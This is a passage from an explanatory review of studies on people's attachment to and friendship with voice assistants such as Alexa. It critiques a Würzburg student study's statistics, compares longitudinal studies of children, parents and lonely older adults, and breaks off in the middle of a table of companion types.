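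Empathy separated the clusters most clearly. In February the friend cluster averaged 3.31 on statements such as "I felt connected to the voice assistant", against 1.69 in the non-friend cluster. The gap is 1.78 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological study. It is harder to judge how much empathy 3.31 represents, because some of the answer ranges in the paper must be wrong. For example, the friend cluster's average rating of the assistant's social status is 3.46 on a scale that supposedly ends at 3, and its average for neuroticism is 4.28 on a scale that supposedly ends at 4. The team gives the range for empathy as 0 to 4, which would put 3.31 near the top. If the team scored the five empathy answers from 1 to 5, 3.31 would be only slightly above the middle.

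Students in the friend cluster liked the assistant more, but they rated it as both more human (2.61 against 1.94 out of 5) and more eerie (3.55 against 2.91). Wienrich and colleagues connect this to the "uncanny valley", the idea that machines unsettle people when they seem almost but not quite human. Students in the friend cluster were also keener to recommend the assistant to others, but they were not significantly keener to go on using one themselves (3.03 against 2.70 out of 5, p = 0.34). Wienrich and colleagues nevertheless write in their general discussion that these students had a greater intention to use voice assistants in future.

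### Whether the friendship grew

The paper's most interesting claim is that friendship developed over time in only one cluster. The figures below cover the 68 students who answered the friendship questionnaire on both dates. The bottom row is the average of the two clusters, weighted by size.

| | 26 November | 11 February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend cluster (36) | 2.30 | 2.82 | +0.52 |
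| Non-friend cluster (32) | 1.65 | 1.53 | −0.12 |
| All 68 students | 1.99 | 2.21 | +0.22 |

The rise in the friend cluster was statistically significant, but the small fall in the other cluster was not. Wienrich and colleagues conclude that the friend cluster "increasingly associated" the assistant with friendship, while the other students' view of it did not change.

The team biased the comparison with November by using the February scores to assign students to clusters. A student's score on any one day depends partly on passing things, such as her mood or whether Alexa misheard her that morning. Students whose February scores happened to be unusually high were more likely to end up in the friend cluster. Those passing influences were mostly absent in November, so the same students would have scored lower then, and the cluster would appear to have risen by February. The non-friend cluster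 would appear to have fallen for the same reason. This is regression to the mean, except that the scores move toward the average in the earlier measurement rather than the later one.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that nobody's feelings really change, that scores are equally spread out on both dates, and that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6. The students are then split into halves by their February scores.

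- The top half of a bell-shaped distribution lies on average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean.
- With a correlation of 0.6, the November scores of the same students lie on average 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 standard deviations above the mean.
- The top half therefore appears to have risen by 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32 standard deviations, and the bottom half appears to have fallen by the same amount.

The standard deviation of the February scores was 0.82, so this comes to a rise of about 0.26 points in one group and an equal fall in the other, without any real change in anyone.

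An artefact of this kind cannot explain everything, because its rises and falls cancel out, while the average across all 68 students rose by 0.22 points. But if every student had warmed to the assistant by that amount, regardless of cluster, adding the artefact would give a rise of 0.48 in the friend cluster and a fall of 0.04 in the non-friend cluster. These figures are close to the +0.52 and −0.12 that the team found. The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, since the team does not report the real one. With a correlation of 0.5, the match is almost exact.

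The data give reasonable evidence that friendship scores rose slightly on average, but very little evidence that they rose in one kind of student and not in another. There may still have been a real difference, which the team could have tested for by forming the clusters from the November scores and following them forward. Regression to the mean would have worked against the claim in that test, because high scorers in November would tend to drift down. The team could also have tested whether scores rose more among lonelier students. Its data are in a public repository, so other researchers could still run both analyses.

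The results for empathy have the same weakness. Between 3 December and 18 February, the friend cluster's average rose from 2.93 to 3.31, while the non-friend cluster's fell from 1.90 to 1.67. The average across the clusters barely changed (2.42 to 2.49, p = 0.53). If the only cause were that students were sorted by their February answers, one would expect a rise in one cluster and a fall in the other that nearly cancel.

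Other measures suggest that little warmth built up. Closeness on the overlapping circles did not change in either cluster. Students' sense that another person was in the room fell from 2.65 in early December to 2.43 in mid-February, with no sign that the clusters differed. Interest may have mattered more than affection. Over nine weeks, the non-friend cluster's average rating of the assistant as stimulating fell from 3.52 to 2.06, while the friend cluster's stayed nearly level (4.71 to 4.56). The non-friend cluster probably did get bored, because its drop is much too large to be explained by the selection of students.

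### What students said to their speakers

The team had complete logs for 27 students in the friend cluster and 21 in the non-friend cluster. The table gives the average number of commands per student over the 118 days.

| Type of command | Friend cluster | Non-friend cluster | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commands | 481 | 398 | 0.71 |
| Music and other media | 261 | 308 | 0.80 |
| Alarm clock and time | 54 | 4 | 0.017 |
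| All social remarks | 52 | 17 | 0.028 |
| Greetings and goodbyes | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.014 |
| "Please", "thank you" and the like | 16 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Insults | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.99 |

The logs do not establish that students who saw the assistant as a friend used it "more frequently", as the abstract states. The team reports averages of 5.55 commands a day in the friend cluster and 3.73 in the non-friend cluster, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Dividing the totals in the table by 118 days gives a smaller gap, 4.1 against 3.4, so the team must have calculated the daily figures some other way. The logs do not rule out a moderate difference either, because a few students in each cluster talked to the assistant far more than the rest, and 48 logs are too few to detect such a difference with so much variation.

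The friend cluster talked to the assistant more socially, at roughly three social remarks a week against one. This is some of the better evidence in the study because it comes from what students said to the device rather than from a questionnaire. They greeted it, addressed it as "you" and asked it things like "How are you?" and "Do you have friends?". Still, the amounts are small. The average of nine greetings and goodbyes in 17 weeks is about one a fortnight, and the number varied a lot between students, so some probably greeted it often and others never.

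The biggest difference in practical use was in requests for alarms and the time. A student who wakes up to a bedside speaker every day has more occasion to say "good morning" to it than one who uses it to play music at parties. Some of the difference in greetings may therefore reflect where students kept the speaker and what they used it for. Students who rely on a device every morning may also become fonder of it, and the logs can't distinguish between these explanations.

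Some of the smaller findings have very little evidence behind them. Wienrich and colleagues write that the friend cluster was more likely to apologise to the assistant, with a p-value of 0.083. The average was 0.11 apologies per student, and the printed figures are consistent with three students apologising once each in almost four months. They also write that the friend cluster was using more words per command by the end of the study, but its average rose only from 3.88 words in the first four weeks to 3.92 in the last four. The non-friend cluster changed more, with commands shrinking from 3.34 words to 2.87, and only 33 students were in this comparison. The researchers acknowledge that command length may simply depend on what people use the assistant for, since it takes more words to set an alarm than to stop a song.

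### The difference in loneliness

The students filled in the six-item De Jong Gierveld scale once, rating each item from 1 to 7. For social loneliness, the friend cluster averaged 3.03 and the non-friend cluster 2.30. For emotional loneliness, the friend cluster averaged 3.88 and the non-friend cluster 3.40. Wienrich and colleagues report both differences as significant.

These results contain a mistake. The team compared the clusters with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. The resulting t and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value. The paper gives t = 2.56 with the same degrees of freedom for both kinds of loneliness, but p = 0.013 for social and p = 0.032 for emotional loneliness, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The PDF and the web version contain the same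 figures.

The printed averages and standard deviations make it possible to redo the sum. For social loneliness the standard deviations were 1.30 and 1.10, in groups of 40 and 32:

standard error = √(1.30²/40 + 1.10²/32) ≈ 0.283

t = (3.03 − 2.30) / 0.283 ≈ 2.58

That agrees with the printed 2.56, allowing for rounding. For emotional loneliness the standard deviations were 1.30 and 0.86:

standard error = √(1.30²/40 + 0.86²/32) ≈ 0.256

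t = (3.88 − 3.40) / 0.256 ≈ 1.88

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, which is just short of the usual threshold of 0.05.

The difference in emotional loneliness may still have been significant in the original data. The printed p-value of 0.032 and effect size of 0.52 both imply a t of about 2.2, which is what you would get if the friend cluster's standard deviation were 1.00 instead of 1.30. Since 1.30 is also the cluster's standard deviation for social loneliness, someone may have copied both it and the t value into the wrong place. Until someone checks the raw data, the social loneliness result is safer to rely on.

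Even that difference is moderate. If scores in both clusters were roughly bell-shaped, a random student from the friend cluster would be socially lonelier than a random student from the non-friend cluster about two times in three. Both clusters also scored below the scale's midpoint of 4 on both kinds of loneliness. Most of the students were not very lonely, and the slightly lonelier ones were slightly less dismissive of the idea that Alexa had some qualities of a friend.

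The flaw in the friendship comparison does not affect the loneliness comparison, because loneliness played no part in forming the clusters and the team is not comparing two dates. A habit of agreeing with questionnaire items is also unlikely to explain the gap in social loneliness. Students with that habit would score higher on friendship but lower on social loneliness, because the three social loneliness items are worded positively. The emotional loneliness items are worded negatively, so the habit could explain part of the difference there.

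The students answered the questions only once, at some point in the four months of free use, when they already had the speakers. The study therefore cannot show whether living with the assistant made anyone more or less lonely, or whether the loneliness came first. Wienrich and colleagues treat loneliness as a lasting trait and write that users' personality "determined" how they saw the assistant, although elsewhere they say that their results "show only correlations". They suggest that the assistant makes up for missing company, which is one of several explanations that would fit.

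The friend cluster also scored higher on fear of closeness (3.72 against 3.19 out of 5) and lack of trust in other people (3.75 against 3.17). It scored somewhat higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.084). Extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness did not differ significantly.

### Many tests, and a narrow sample

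The team compared many things besides loneliness. If two groups do not really differ, a test with a threshold of 0.05 will still give a "significant" result one time in 20, so a team that runs many tests should expect some false positives. Wienrich and colleagues corrected for this in the follow-up tests of their analyses over time, but they used an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 for all comparisons between clusters.

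The researchers ran 11 comparisons of personality, loneliness and attitudes to relationships. With 11 unrelated tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0045. None of the 11 results meets that threshold. The closest is social loneliness, with a p-value of 0.013. Bonferroni is a strict standard for an exploratory study. Four of the 11 results had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one such result in every two studies like this. But lonely people also tend to be wary of closeness and slow to trust, so the four results are partly the same finding measured several ways. The link with loneliness is worth testing in a larger study designed for that purpose.

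The log results are weaker. The team compared 43 kinds of command and found six differences with p-values below 0.05, when about two would be expected by chance. The smallest p-value was 0.014, so none of the six would survive a Bonferroni correction, which would require 0.0012. The difference in empathy would survive that correction, but feeling connected to an assistant is so close to seeing it as a friend that a large difference is unsurprising.

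The researchers list several limitations. The students were very young, mostly women and, by the researchers' description, tech-savvy. They used only Alexa or Google Assistant. The researchers could not check whether the students had made the speakers part of their daily lives, and some log files were empty, either because of technical problems or because the students had lost interest.

The paper does not mention that the study had no comparison group. All the students received a speaker and answered questions about their relationship with it every week or two. Being asked so often whether a machine is trustworthy or likeable may lead people to think about it in those terms, which could explain some of the small average rise in friendship scores.

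The students' age limits how far the results apply to the people for whom companionship from a speaker might matter most. A 19-year-old at university usually has classmates nearby and plenty of other people to contact. Someone in their eighties who lives alone may respond quite differently to a voice assistant.

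## How attachment to voice assistants changes over weeks, months and years

The students in Würzburg gave their assistants slightly higher friendship scores after 11 weeks, but it is still unclear whether such feelings keep growing, level off or fade once people have had the device at home for a year. Other studies have followed users for between three weeks and two and a half years. In several of them, interest in the device dropped once it was no longer new. Feelings towards the assistant changed less predictably, with some adults growing fonder of it and others less fond. The clearest lasting attachments were in children aged about five to seven.

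### The first weeks

Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, put Amazon Echo Dots in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83. None had used a voice assistant before, and all but one lived alone. The team interviewed them at setup and at the end of each of the next three weeks. It also collected device logs and asked them daily, by automated phone call, whether they had used Alexa. All seven stayed in the study through the final interview.

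Four of them changed their view of the device. Two came to see it as more of a companion and two as less of one. An 83-year-old woman called Alexa "company" in the first week but compared it to "talking to a program" in the third. A 65-year-old man first said that having Alexa was like talking to a companion, but ended up calling it "a good object to have". Both had tried Alexa's chat feature and been disappointed. The man said it asked him questions instead of responding, and the woman suspected that it "probably says the same thing to everybody". These complaints are about a command-based assistant, so people may lose this sense of companionship less often with generative ones.

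The other two became friendlier toward the assistant. A 71-year-old woman felt odd talking to a machine at first but came to consider Alexa "an invisible friend". A 65-year-old woman had felt silly talking to it, but by the third week she was wishing it good morning and thanking it.

Their feelings seem to have changed early. By the end of the first week, the woman who had felt odd was saying that she "wasn't in the house alone", and the one who had felt silly thought it "awfully sweet" that Alexa said goodnight to her. They may have got over their embarrassment within a few days, rather than growing steadily more attached over three weeks.

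Views also shifted from one moment to the next. One woman thought of the speaker as an object when it was silent and as a person when it answered her. The 83-year-old said it was like having someone in the room, but she didn't use it from the kitchen next door, where it seemed more like a phone. If people's views vary this much within a day, two interviews three weeks apart may differ without any lasting change. Seven people are too few to show which direction of change is more common, and the daily calls may have prompted them to use Alexa more, as Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge.

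Politeness was also a poor guide to attachment in this study. The woman with the "invisible friend" was one of only two participants who did not say "please" or "thank you" to Alexa.

Users also spend the first weeks learning how to make themselves understood. Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, gave Echo Dots to nine families with children and no experience of voice assistants. The families used them freely for five weeks, and the team made three home visits. When Alexa misunderstood them, both adults and children became less likely to just repeat the request. Their other ways of fixing a misunderstanding did not change, and age made no significant difference.

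That finding is about communication, and it is unclear how it bears on attachment. Pradhan and colleagues' participants tended to see Alexa as an object when it failed to respond, so fewer failed exchanges might help it seem like company. But having to rephrase a request until it works also reminds people that they are talking to a machine.

### When the device stops being new

The novelty effect is the tendency to use or like a device more because it is new. It is a problem for short studies, since a researcher who gives someone a smart speaker and returns after three weeks may be measuring curiosity. The older adults whom Jones and colleagues studied talked to their speakers far less in the second month, though part of that drop may have occurred because they no longer had to meet a daily minimum.

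*A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface?* (Mascheroni, 2024) describes the same effect in families. Mascheroni's team visited 20 families in and around Milan three times over about 14 months. Conversations with the speaker were brief and became rarer as the novelty wore off, and some children forgot that the device was there. One mother recalled that her six-year-old used to ask Alexa questions such as which animal was the biggest in the world, but now did so "very seldom". She said this at the first visit, so the researchers had not observed the decline themselves, and the study had no device logs to check such accounts against.

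Newness can also hold attachment back, as it did for the two women who felt odd or silly at first. In a study by Kim and Choudhury, older adults named companionship as a benefit only in the later phase. They may have needed time to feel at ease with a talking machine, or the convenience may have become too familiar to mention, which left more room for companionship in their answers. Either way, someone could use a speaker less than in the first week but feel more comfortable with it, so fewer commands don't prove that attachment is falling.

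There is also no reason to expect everyone to follow the same course. *Technology Domestication in Later Life*, a study of how older people make a new technology part of their daily lives, followed 19 women aged 75 to 90 for three months after they received Google Home speakers. It used interviews, observations and weekly surveys, and identified three patterns among the women.

The timing of the first questionnaire therefore matters a lot. The Würzburg team first measured friendship about four weeks in, so they would have missed any burst of enthusiasm in the first few days, or any early rise as the students got used to talking to the device.

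### Whether practical use turns into social use

Someone who relies on Alexa for alarms and shopping lists might gradually start chatting to it. *A tool or a social being?* (2024) tested this idea by surveying 354 voice assistant users twice over two months. The survey covered functional use (giving the assistant tasks), relational use, self-disclosure (telling the assistant personal things) and privacy concerns.

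The study used a cross-lagged panel model. This predicts each kind of use in the second survey from both kinds in the first:

later relational use = a × earlier relational use + b × earlier functional use + error

later functional use = c × earlier functional use + d × earlier relational use + error

Each equation controls for how much people initially reported of the behaviour it predicts. So b shows whether heavy practical users became more social with the assistant than their earlier social use would predict, and d shows whether heavy social users came to use it more for practical tasks than their earlier practical use would predict.

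People who talked to the assistant socially went on to use it more for tasks, but using it for tasks did not lead to more social use. If anything it led to less, because people who used the assistant for tasks told it less about themselves, and people who told it less were less social with it later. Social users told it more about themselves, and this predicted more social use. Telling the assistant more also made people more concerned about privacy, but the concern did not make them disclose less afterwards.

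*A tool or a social being?* describes both kinds of use as reinforcing themselves over time, but this does not necessarily mean that use grew. A positive value of *a* means that the more social users at the first survey were still the more social users two months later, whether average use rose or fell. For example, if three people make 20, 10 and 4 social remarks a week at the first survey and 10, 5 and 2 at the second, the first survey predicts the second perfectly, with *a* = 0.5, even though everyone's social use has halved.

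Such a model is also weaker evidence of causation than its arrows make it look. A talkative person may tell the assistant more about themselves and chat to it more in both surveys, without either habit causing the other. The self-disclosure explanation has three steps, so with only two surveys, at least two steps must be measured at the same time.

Still, the result counts against the idea that people who use an assistant for tasks like setting alarms gradually come to see it as a friend. It raises doubts about whether the Würzburg students could have grown fonder of the assistant by relying on its alarms every morning. It is also consistent with the early friendliness of some of Pradhan and colleagues' participants. People who are going to treat the assistant socially may well start soon after they get it.

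### Young children over a year or more

Garg and Sengupta (2020), in *He Is Just Like Me*, studied much longer periods, using Google Home logs from 18 American families that covered an average of 58 weeks per family. They also interviewed parents and children separately. Each family member had a profile, so the researchers could work out who had given a command. They could not use about an eighth of the 38,465 commands in the logs because neither the text nor the audio was available.

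Children aged five to seven kept treating the speaker as a person. They believed it had thoughts and feelings, and some described it as a best friend or a family member. A five-year-old boy said he missed it when he was out and thought it missed him too. A six-year-old girl had named hers after her best friend, who had died in a road accident. Children over seven were more likely to test the device's intelligence and call it stupid when it failed.

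By contrast, Garg and Sengupta found no evidence that any of the parents personified the speaker, though parents in 11 of the 18 families admitted depending on it. Parents used it to run their lights and heating, and some had it tell their children to tidy up or eat their vegetables, because the children were more willing to listen to Google.

Logs and interviews sometimes gave different impressions of the same child. Until week 52, one six-year-old girl mostly played games with the speaker, had emotional conversations with it and asked it questions about itself. She then moved on to music and controlling other devices, and stopped telling it how she felt. Garg and Sengupta report that she still treated it as a person, although judging by the logs alone, her attachment would seem to have faded.

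Her family also didn't use the speaker between weeks 5 and 30. They kept it unplugged for many of those weeks because they doubted that it was useful and worried that it was always listening. Her mother later said they were "hooked". In a three-month study, this family would have appeared to have given up on the device. Such breaks were common, and families had an average of 15 weeks in which no one used the device.

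The evidence that attachment lasts has two weaknesses. The team interviewed each family only once, so it had to infer how the children felt at other times from the logs. The children were also growing up. One four-year-old girl began asking Google Home "Do you love me?" and did so at least every other week for six months. Her mother said she eventually grew out of it. She may have tired of the speaker or reached an age when the question no longer interested her. The study had no comparison group of older and younger new owners, so it can't show which explanation is right.

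Some of the children in Milan also kept up this kind of talk. At Mascheroni's third visit, more than a year into the study, an eight-year-old was asking Alexa whether it liked Nutella. This is compatible with a general decline in use, since a child can speak to the device less often and still speak to it as though it were a person.

### Parents over two and a half years

Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues ran the longest follow-up of adults, reported in *Are Voice Assistants Becoming Family Members?* (2025). They surveyed 128 parents with a voice assistant at home every six months for two and a half years. Parents reported how often they and their children used the assistant and how connected each felt to it. They also reported how useful and how human it seemed to them, and what they felt towards it.

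Parents who enjoyed the assistant used it more, as did those who associated its absence with sadness. Parents reported little feeling of friendship toward it, and such feelings had no significant effect on use. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that parents value the assistant as a useful and enjoyable tool and seem to resist seeing it as a friend.

Sadness at losing a device is a form of attachment, but people can feel it without seeing the device as a friend, as they might with an old car. This helps explain the parents in Garg and Sengupta's study, who depended on their speakers without personifying them. A questionnaire item about missing the assistant may therefore produce much higher scores than one about friendship, and researchers who combine the two in a single attachment score could report a bond that few owners would recognise.

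Some of the low friendship ratings may reflect reluctance to admit such feelings. The children's results need more caution, because parents supplied them, and a parent who thinks of the speaker as a gadget may not notice that a five-year-old sees it as a friend. All the adults in this survey had at least one child, so they are not the people most likely to want company from a machine.

### How dropout can make attachment seem to grow

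Long studies lose participants, and the people who care least about the device have the least reason to stay. If they leave, average attachment can rise even though nobody has become more attached.

Suppose ten new owners rate their attachment from 1 to 6. Four score 1, three score 2, two score 3 and one scores 4, which gives an average of 2.0. Six months later, the four who scored 1 have stopped using the speaker and answering the questionnaires. The other six still respond, but each rates their attachment half a point lower than before.

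| | At the start | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 2.00 (10 people) | 2.17 (6 people) |
| The six who stayed | 2.67 | 2.17 |

The top row shows a small rise, although every person who stayed became less attached. The bottom row removes this false rise by comparing the same people on both dates. The Würzburg team also compared the same 68 students on both dates, so people leaving in between cannot explain the small average increase it found. But this method still covers only those who stayed, so it understates the overall decline when the people who leave have lost more attachment than the rest.

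Researchers can introduce the same bias when they recruit participants. Garg and Sengupta accepted only families with a child who actively used the speaker, which excluded families whose children had lost interest. Another 33 households qualified but had at least one member who would not share the logs, and people with that much distrust of the device are probably less attached to it.

Mascheroni's study is useful here because families did not need a speaker to take part. Thirteen of the 20 had one at some point, including two whose children used one at their father's home. Only one family left the study, after the first interview. Two others gave up their speakers but stayed in the study, so the researchers could ask them why.

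One of the two had concerns about privacy. The other was a mother who hid the Echo in a drawer, partly because of constant fights over the music and partly because her five-year-old talked to it as if another person were in the house, which frightened her. The boy was not very attached to Alexa and said he had wanted to flush it down the toilet, but his case shows that dropout can also bias results in the opposite direction. If parents remove speakers that their children treat as people, a study of current users will underestimate how often children do this.

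Horstmann and colleagues surveyed parents who already had an assistant at home, which left out people who had tried one and got rid of it. Leaving them out should have raised the friendship ratings, which makes the low ratings among adults more convincing.

### Patterns across the studies

The most consistent finding is that social feelings do not grow just because people own or use the device for longer. Practical use did not lead to more social use over two months, and parents who had come to depend on a speaker still thought of it as a tool. The main numerical evidence for growth is the Würzburg students' small average rise over 11 weeks. Some older adults did, however, come to see the assistant as company. Interviews with a handful of people show that this happens, but not how often.

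People also often use voice assistants less over time, but this doesn't reliably show how their feelings have changed. The little girl who stopped telling Google Home how she felt still regarded it as a person, and people can lose their embarrassment at the same time as their curiosity. To find out whether attachment has changed, researchers need to ask about it directly and repeatedly, including in homes where the speaker is no longer used.

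The largest gap in the research is on older people who live alone. Pradhan and colleagues studied them for three weeks but did not score their attachment, and the surveys that lasted for years were of parents.

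## Why loneliness and friendship with the device go together

The Würzburg students who saw more qualities of a friend in their assistant were also socially lonelier. Loneliness and friendship with a device could be connected in at least four ways.

| Explanation | How it would work | Compared with other users, people who befriend the device should be | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Lonely people lack company and look for it in the device | Lonelier | Loneliness rises, then friendship rises |
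| Relief | The device's company eases loneliness | Less lonely | Friendship rises, then loneliness falls |
| Dependence | People who rely on the device see less of others | Lonelier | Friendship rises, then loneliness rises |
| Common cause | Something else, such as living alone, produces both | Lonelier | Neither follows from the other |

Relief alone cannot explain the Würzburg result, because it would make the students who felt closest to the assistant less lonely than the rest. But relief could still occur alongside substitution. People who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, even when the pills work. Similarly, lonely people might befriend an assistant, feel a little less lonely as a result and still be lonelier than people who never wanted its company.

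### The three-factor theory

Substitution has a well-known theory behind it. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three things determine how readily people anthropomorphise:

- Elicited agent knowledge is the knowledge that a thing brings to mind. People know a great deal about other people, and a device with a name and a human-like voice prompts them to use that knowledge.
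- Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what a thing will do. An owner whose speaker keeps playing the wrong song may decide that Alexa is in a mood, which is at least a familiar kind of reason.
- Sociality motivation is the wish for social contact. People who lack it may notice social cues more, or may actively look for something to connect with.

Only sociality motivation concerns loneliness. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that devices will seem more human to lonelier people. People may still not see such a device as a friend, since it can seem both human and unpleasant.

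In 2008, Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people anthropomorphised more, as did people whom the researchers had made to feel lonely. Later results were mixed, according to *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024). A replication with 178 people found the same correlation, but a much larger one, *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024), found little or no sign that lonelier people anthropomorphised gadgets or pets more. It tested 885 Americans online, after reviewers had approved the study plan.

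The larger study did support another part of the theory, effectance motivation. People anthropomorphised gadgets less when they thought the gadgets were easier to control.

*Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750* acknowledges that many answers in the failed replication were at the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation for loneliness to explain. The replication also reused the gadgets from the 2008 study, which predates smart speakers by six years, and did not repeat the experiments that made people feel lonely. It therefore casts doubt on a general link between lasting loneliness and anthropomorphism, but provides less evidence about brief loneliness or devices that talk back.

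Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) reports on three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others saw robots as more human.

### Feeling lonely now and being lonely in general

These results may conflict because momentary and lasting loneliness have different effects. Someone who feels lonely this evening may welcome any friendly voice, while someone who has been lonely for years may expect little from it. Earlier studies of robots suggested this difference. When researchers made people feel lonely, those people rated robots as warmer and friendlier, but people with lasting loneliness attributed fewer human traits to robots and found them less socially attractive.

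Horstmann and Boußard tested both kinds of loneliness in one experiment in *How do Lonely, Young Adults Perceive Interactive Technologies With Varying Human-Likeness?* Each of 101 adults aged 18 to 35, most of them students, talked for about ten minutes with either Alexa or a small humanoid robot called Nao. The device asked about their lives, their wishes, and happy and sad experiences, answering each question about itself first. For half of them it spoke like a person ("this makes me happy"), and for the other half like a machine ("your response has been saved and processed"). An experimenter in the next room secretly chose its replies.

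Afterwards, participants reported how lonely they felt at that moment, rated the device and answered questions about their general loneliness. The table shows how much each rating, on a five-point scale, changed for every extra point of loneliness.

| Rating of the device | Momentary loneliness (1–5) | General loneliness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability | +0.14 (p = 0.14) | −0.17 (p = 0.057) |
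| Competence | −0.09 (p = 0.28) | −0.09 (p = 0.26) |
| Overall evaluation | +0.01 (p = 0.95) | −0.17 (p = 0.13) |

Neither kind of loneliness significantly predicted any rating. The two estimates for sociability have the signs that earlier work would suggest, and the one for general loneliness is close to significance. Even if that effect is real, it is small. A participant two points lonelier than another would rate the device only about a third of a point less sociable.

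The experiment was a weak test of momentary loneliness because hardly anyone was lonely, with an average score of 1.66 on a scale that starts at 1. Horstmann and Boußard suggest that talking to the device had cheered everyone up, but they did not measure momentary loneliness beforehand or include a group that skipped the conversation, so the participants may simply not have been lonely that day. Missing answers weakened the test of general loneliness by removing 14 participants, leaving 87.

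The device's way of talking mattered more than the listener's loneliness. Participants rated the human-like version as clearly more sociable than the machine-like one (3.58 against 3.11), even though they did not rate its speech as more human when asked directly. A generative voice assistant that talks like a person may therefore appeal to both lonely and less lonely users.

*You Are Not Alone* (Choi and Choi, 2023), a survey of 292 owners who had used a voice assistant for at least a month, found the opposite pattern for loneliness. Like the participants in the experiment, the owners were young, with an average age of 24. Lonelier owners found the assistant more attractive as a conversation partner (standardised coefficient 0.33, a moderate link). They were also less worried about privacy and more satisfied. Choi and Choi say they measured "social loneliness", but they used the three-item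 scale from Hughes and colleagues, which does not separate social from emotional loneliness.

Choi and Choi propose that loneliness makes the assistant more attractive to owners, attraction makes them more satisfied, and satisfaction makes them want to keep using it. Loneliness did not directly predict whether owners intended to keep using the assistant. Multiplying the three links (0.33 × 0.34 × 0.76) gives about 0.09, and the paper's figure for the whole chain is 0.047, so the effect is small either way. The order of the links is also an assumption, because all the answers come from a single survey and a model with the order reversed would fit them equally well.

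The two studies may disagree because they recruited different people. The laboratory participants talked to whichever device the researchers gave them, whereas the owners had chosen to own theirs. Lonely people who find a talking speaker depressing are unlikely to own one, so the lonely owners in a survey are mostly those who like it. The Würzburg students had not bought their speakers, so this selection is a less convincing explanation for their results.

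### What users say helps

Interviews are better for learning what people get from the device. For *Like another human being in the room*, Astell and Clayton (2024) followed five residents of a supported housing scheme in Britain, where older people have their own flats but share meals and social activities. The residents were aged 87 to 95 (average 90), and all had been widowed. Each had a Google Home speaker for eight weeks and gave an interview before and after.

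Jack, aged 92, had recently lost his wife after 76 years and said he was lonely most of the day. Evenings were worst, when everyone went back to their rooms after dinner. He used the speaker for an alarm and the radio news in the morning, for help with his crossword in the early evening, and then for classical music until bedtime. He said it was "like another human being in the room" and that losing it would be like losing somebody in his flat.

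Jean, aged 87, also spoke of "a presence in the room", but she valued being in charge of it too. She could sit on her patio and tell the speaker to play whatever music she liked, without getting up. Astell and Clayton call this agency, meaning some control over one's own situation. Many older people wait for their families to ring or visit, and a phone call depends on somebody answering, but a speaker is available whenever its owner wants to hear a voice.

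Among the five residents, loneliness did not consistently go with seeing the device as a friend. Peter, aged 95, said he was rarely or never lonely, yet he described the speaker as a companion that was "becoming a friend". Angela was sometimes lonely but used hers only for listening, mostly to music. She said it filled the gap between television programmes. Astell and Clayton suggest from this that it gave her something like a chat with a companion, but music alone could fill that gap.

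The study is also weak evidence that the speakers reduced loneliness. Astell and Clayton asked the residents a standard loneliness question before they received the speakers, but report no score afterwards. They state that the three lonelier residents felt less lonely, but Angela's published remarks are about how such devices could help isolated people in general. Jean still said, "I always feel lonely, that is part of my personality". The house manager chose the participants, and the project was called #VoiceForLoneliness, so the residents may well have known what answer the organisers hoped for.

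Participants in a University of Michigan–Flint study were much less enthusiastic. Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) gave an Echo Dot and a smart light bulb to 13 people who lived alone, as reported in *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*. Twelve were women, and the average age was 76. After eight weeks, all 13 described the device mainly as a useful tool, and 12 said their sense of social connection had not changed.

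One participant had hoped for "more of a person feeling" and was disappointed. Another enjoyed a personal greeting from Alexa and wanted to keep talking, but found that "she's gone". A third said, "I just don't know how that gadget helps anything with loneliness". A more talkative assistant might satisfy the first two, but seems unlikely to resolve the third participant's doubt.

Even so, 12 of the 13 appreciated having the device around, so people can evidently enjoy its presence without seeing it as a companion. They liked its greetings, jokes and music, and one described saying hello to it and hearing "good morning" as "signs of life".

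The large drop in loneliness scores in this study is puzzling because most participants said that nothing had changed. Tang and colleagues scored the three-item scale in reverse, so higher totals meant less loneliness. Converted to the usual scoring from 3 to 9, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.1. The researchers' weekly check-ins may have been welcome company, and regression to the mean could also have contributed. Some people may have been reluctant to credit a gadget with making them less lonely. Tang and colleagues say in their limitations that they do not claim a measurable change, which is right because the study had no comparison group.

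The device also brought some families together. One participant had a dance party with a son and grandson and said it had strengthened their connection. Another had been phoning a daughter through Alexa without realising it. *Voice-Activated Virtual Home Assistant Use and Social Isolation and Loneliness* (Corbett, Wright and colleagues, 2021) describes a German study of 11 older people with smart displays, many of whom made video calls several times a week. The participants reported feeling less lonely over time, but the study had no comparison group either, and research on video calls to care homes has been inconclusive.

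Calls could ease loneliness without any friendship with the device, so the relief explanation in the table holds only if the assistant's own company helps. Jack's account supports that, but most of the Michigan accounts do not.

Corbett and colleagues point out that Pradhan's team thought Alexa reduced loneliness in the moment rather than overall. Jack might feel better every evening while the music is playing and still tell a researcher who asks about his life in general that he is lonely without his wife.

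### From assistant to lover

People use the word "companion" for quite different relationships. Griffin and Powell sorted the descriptions in the 30 papers they reviewed into five types, ordered from least to most parasocial.

| Type | Papers | How users see the device |
|---|---|---|
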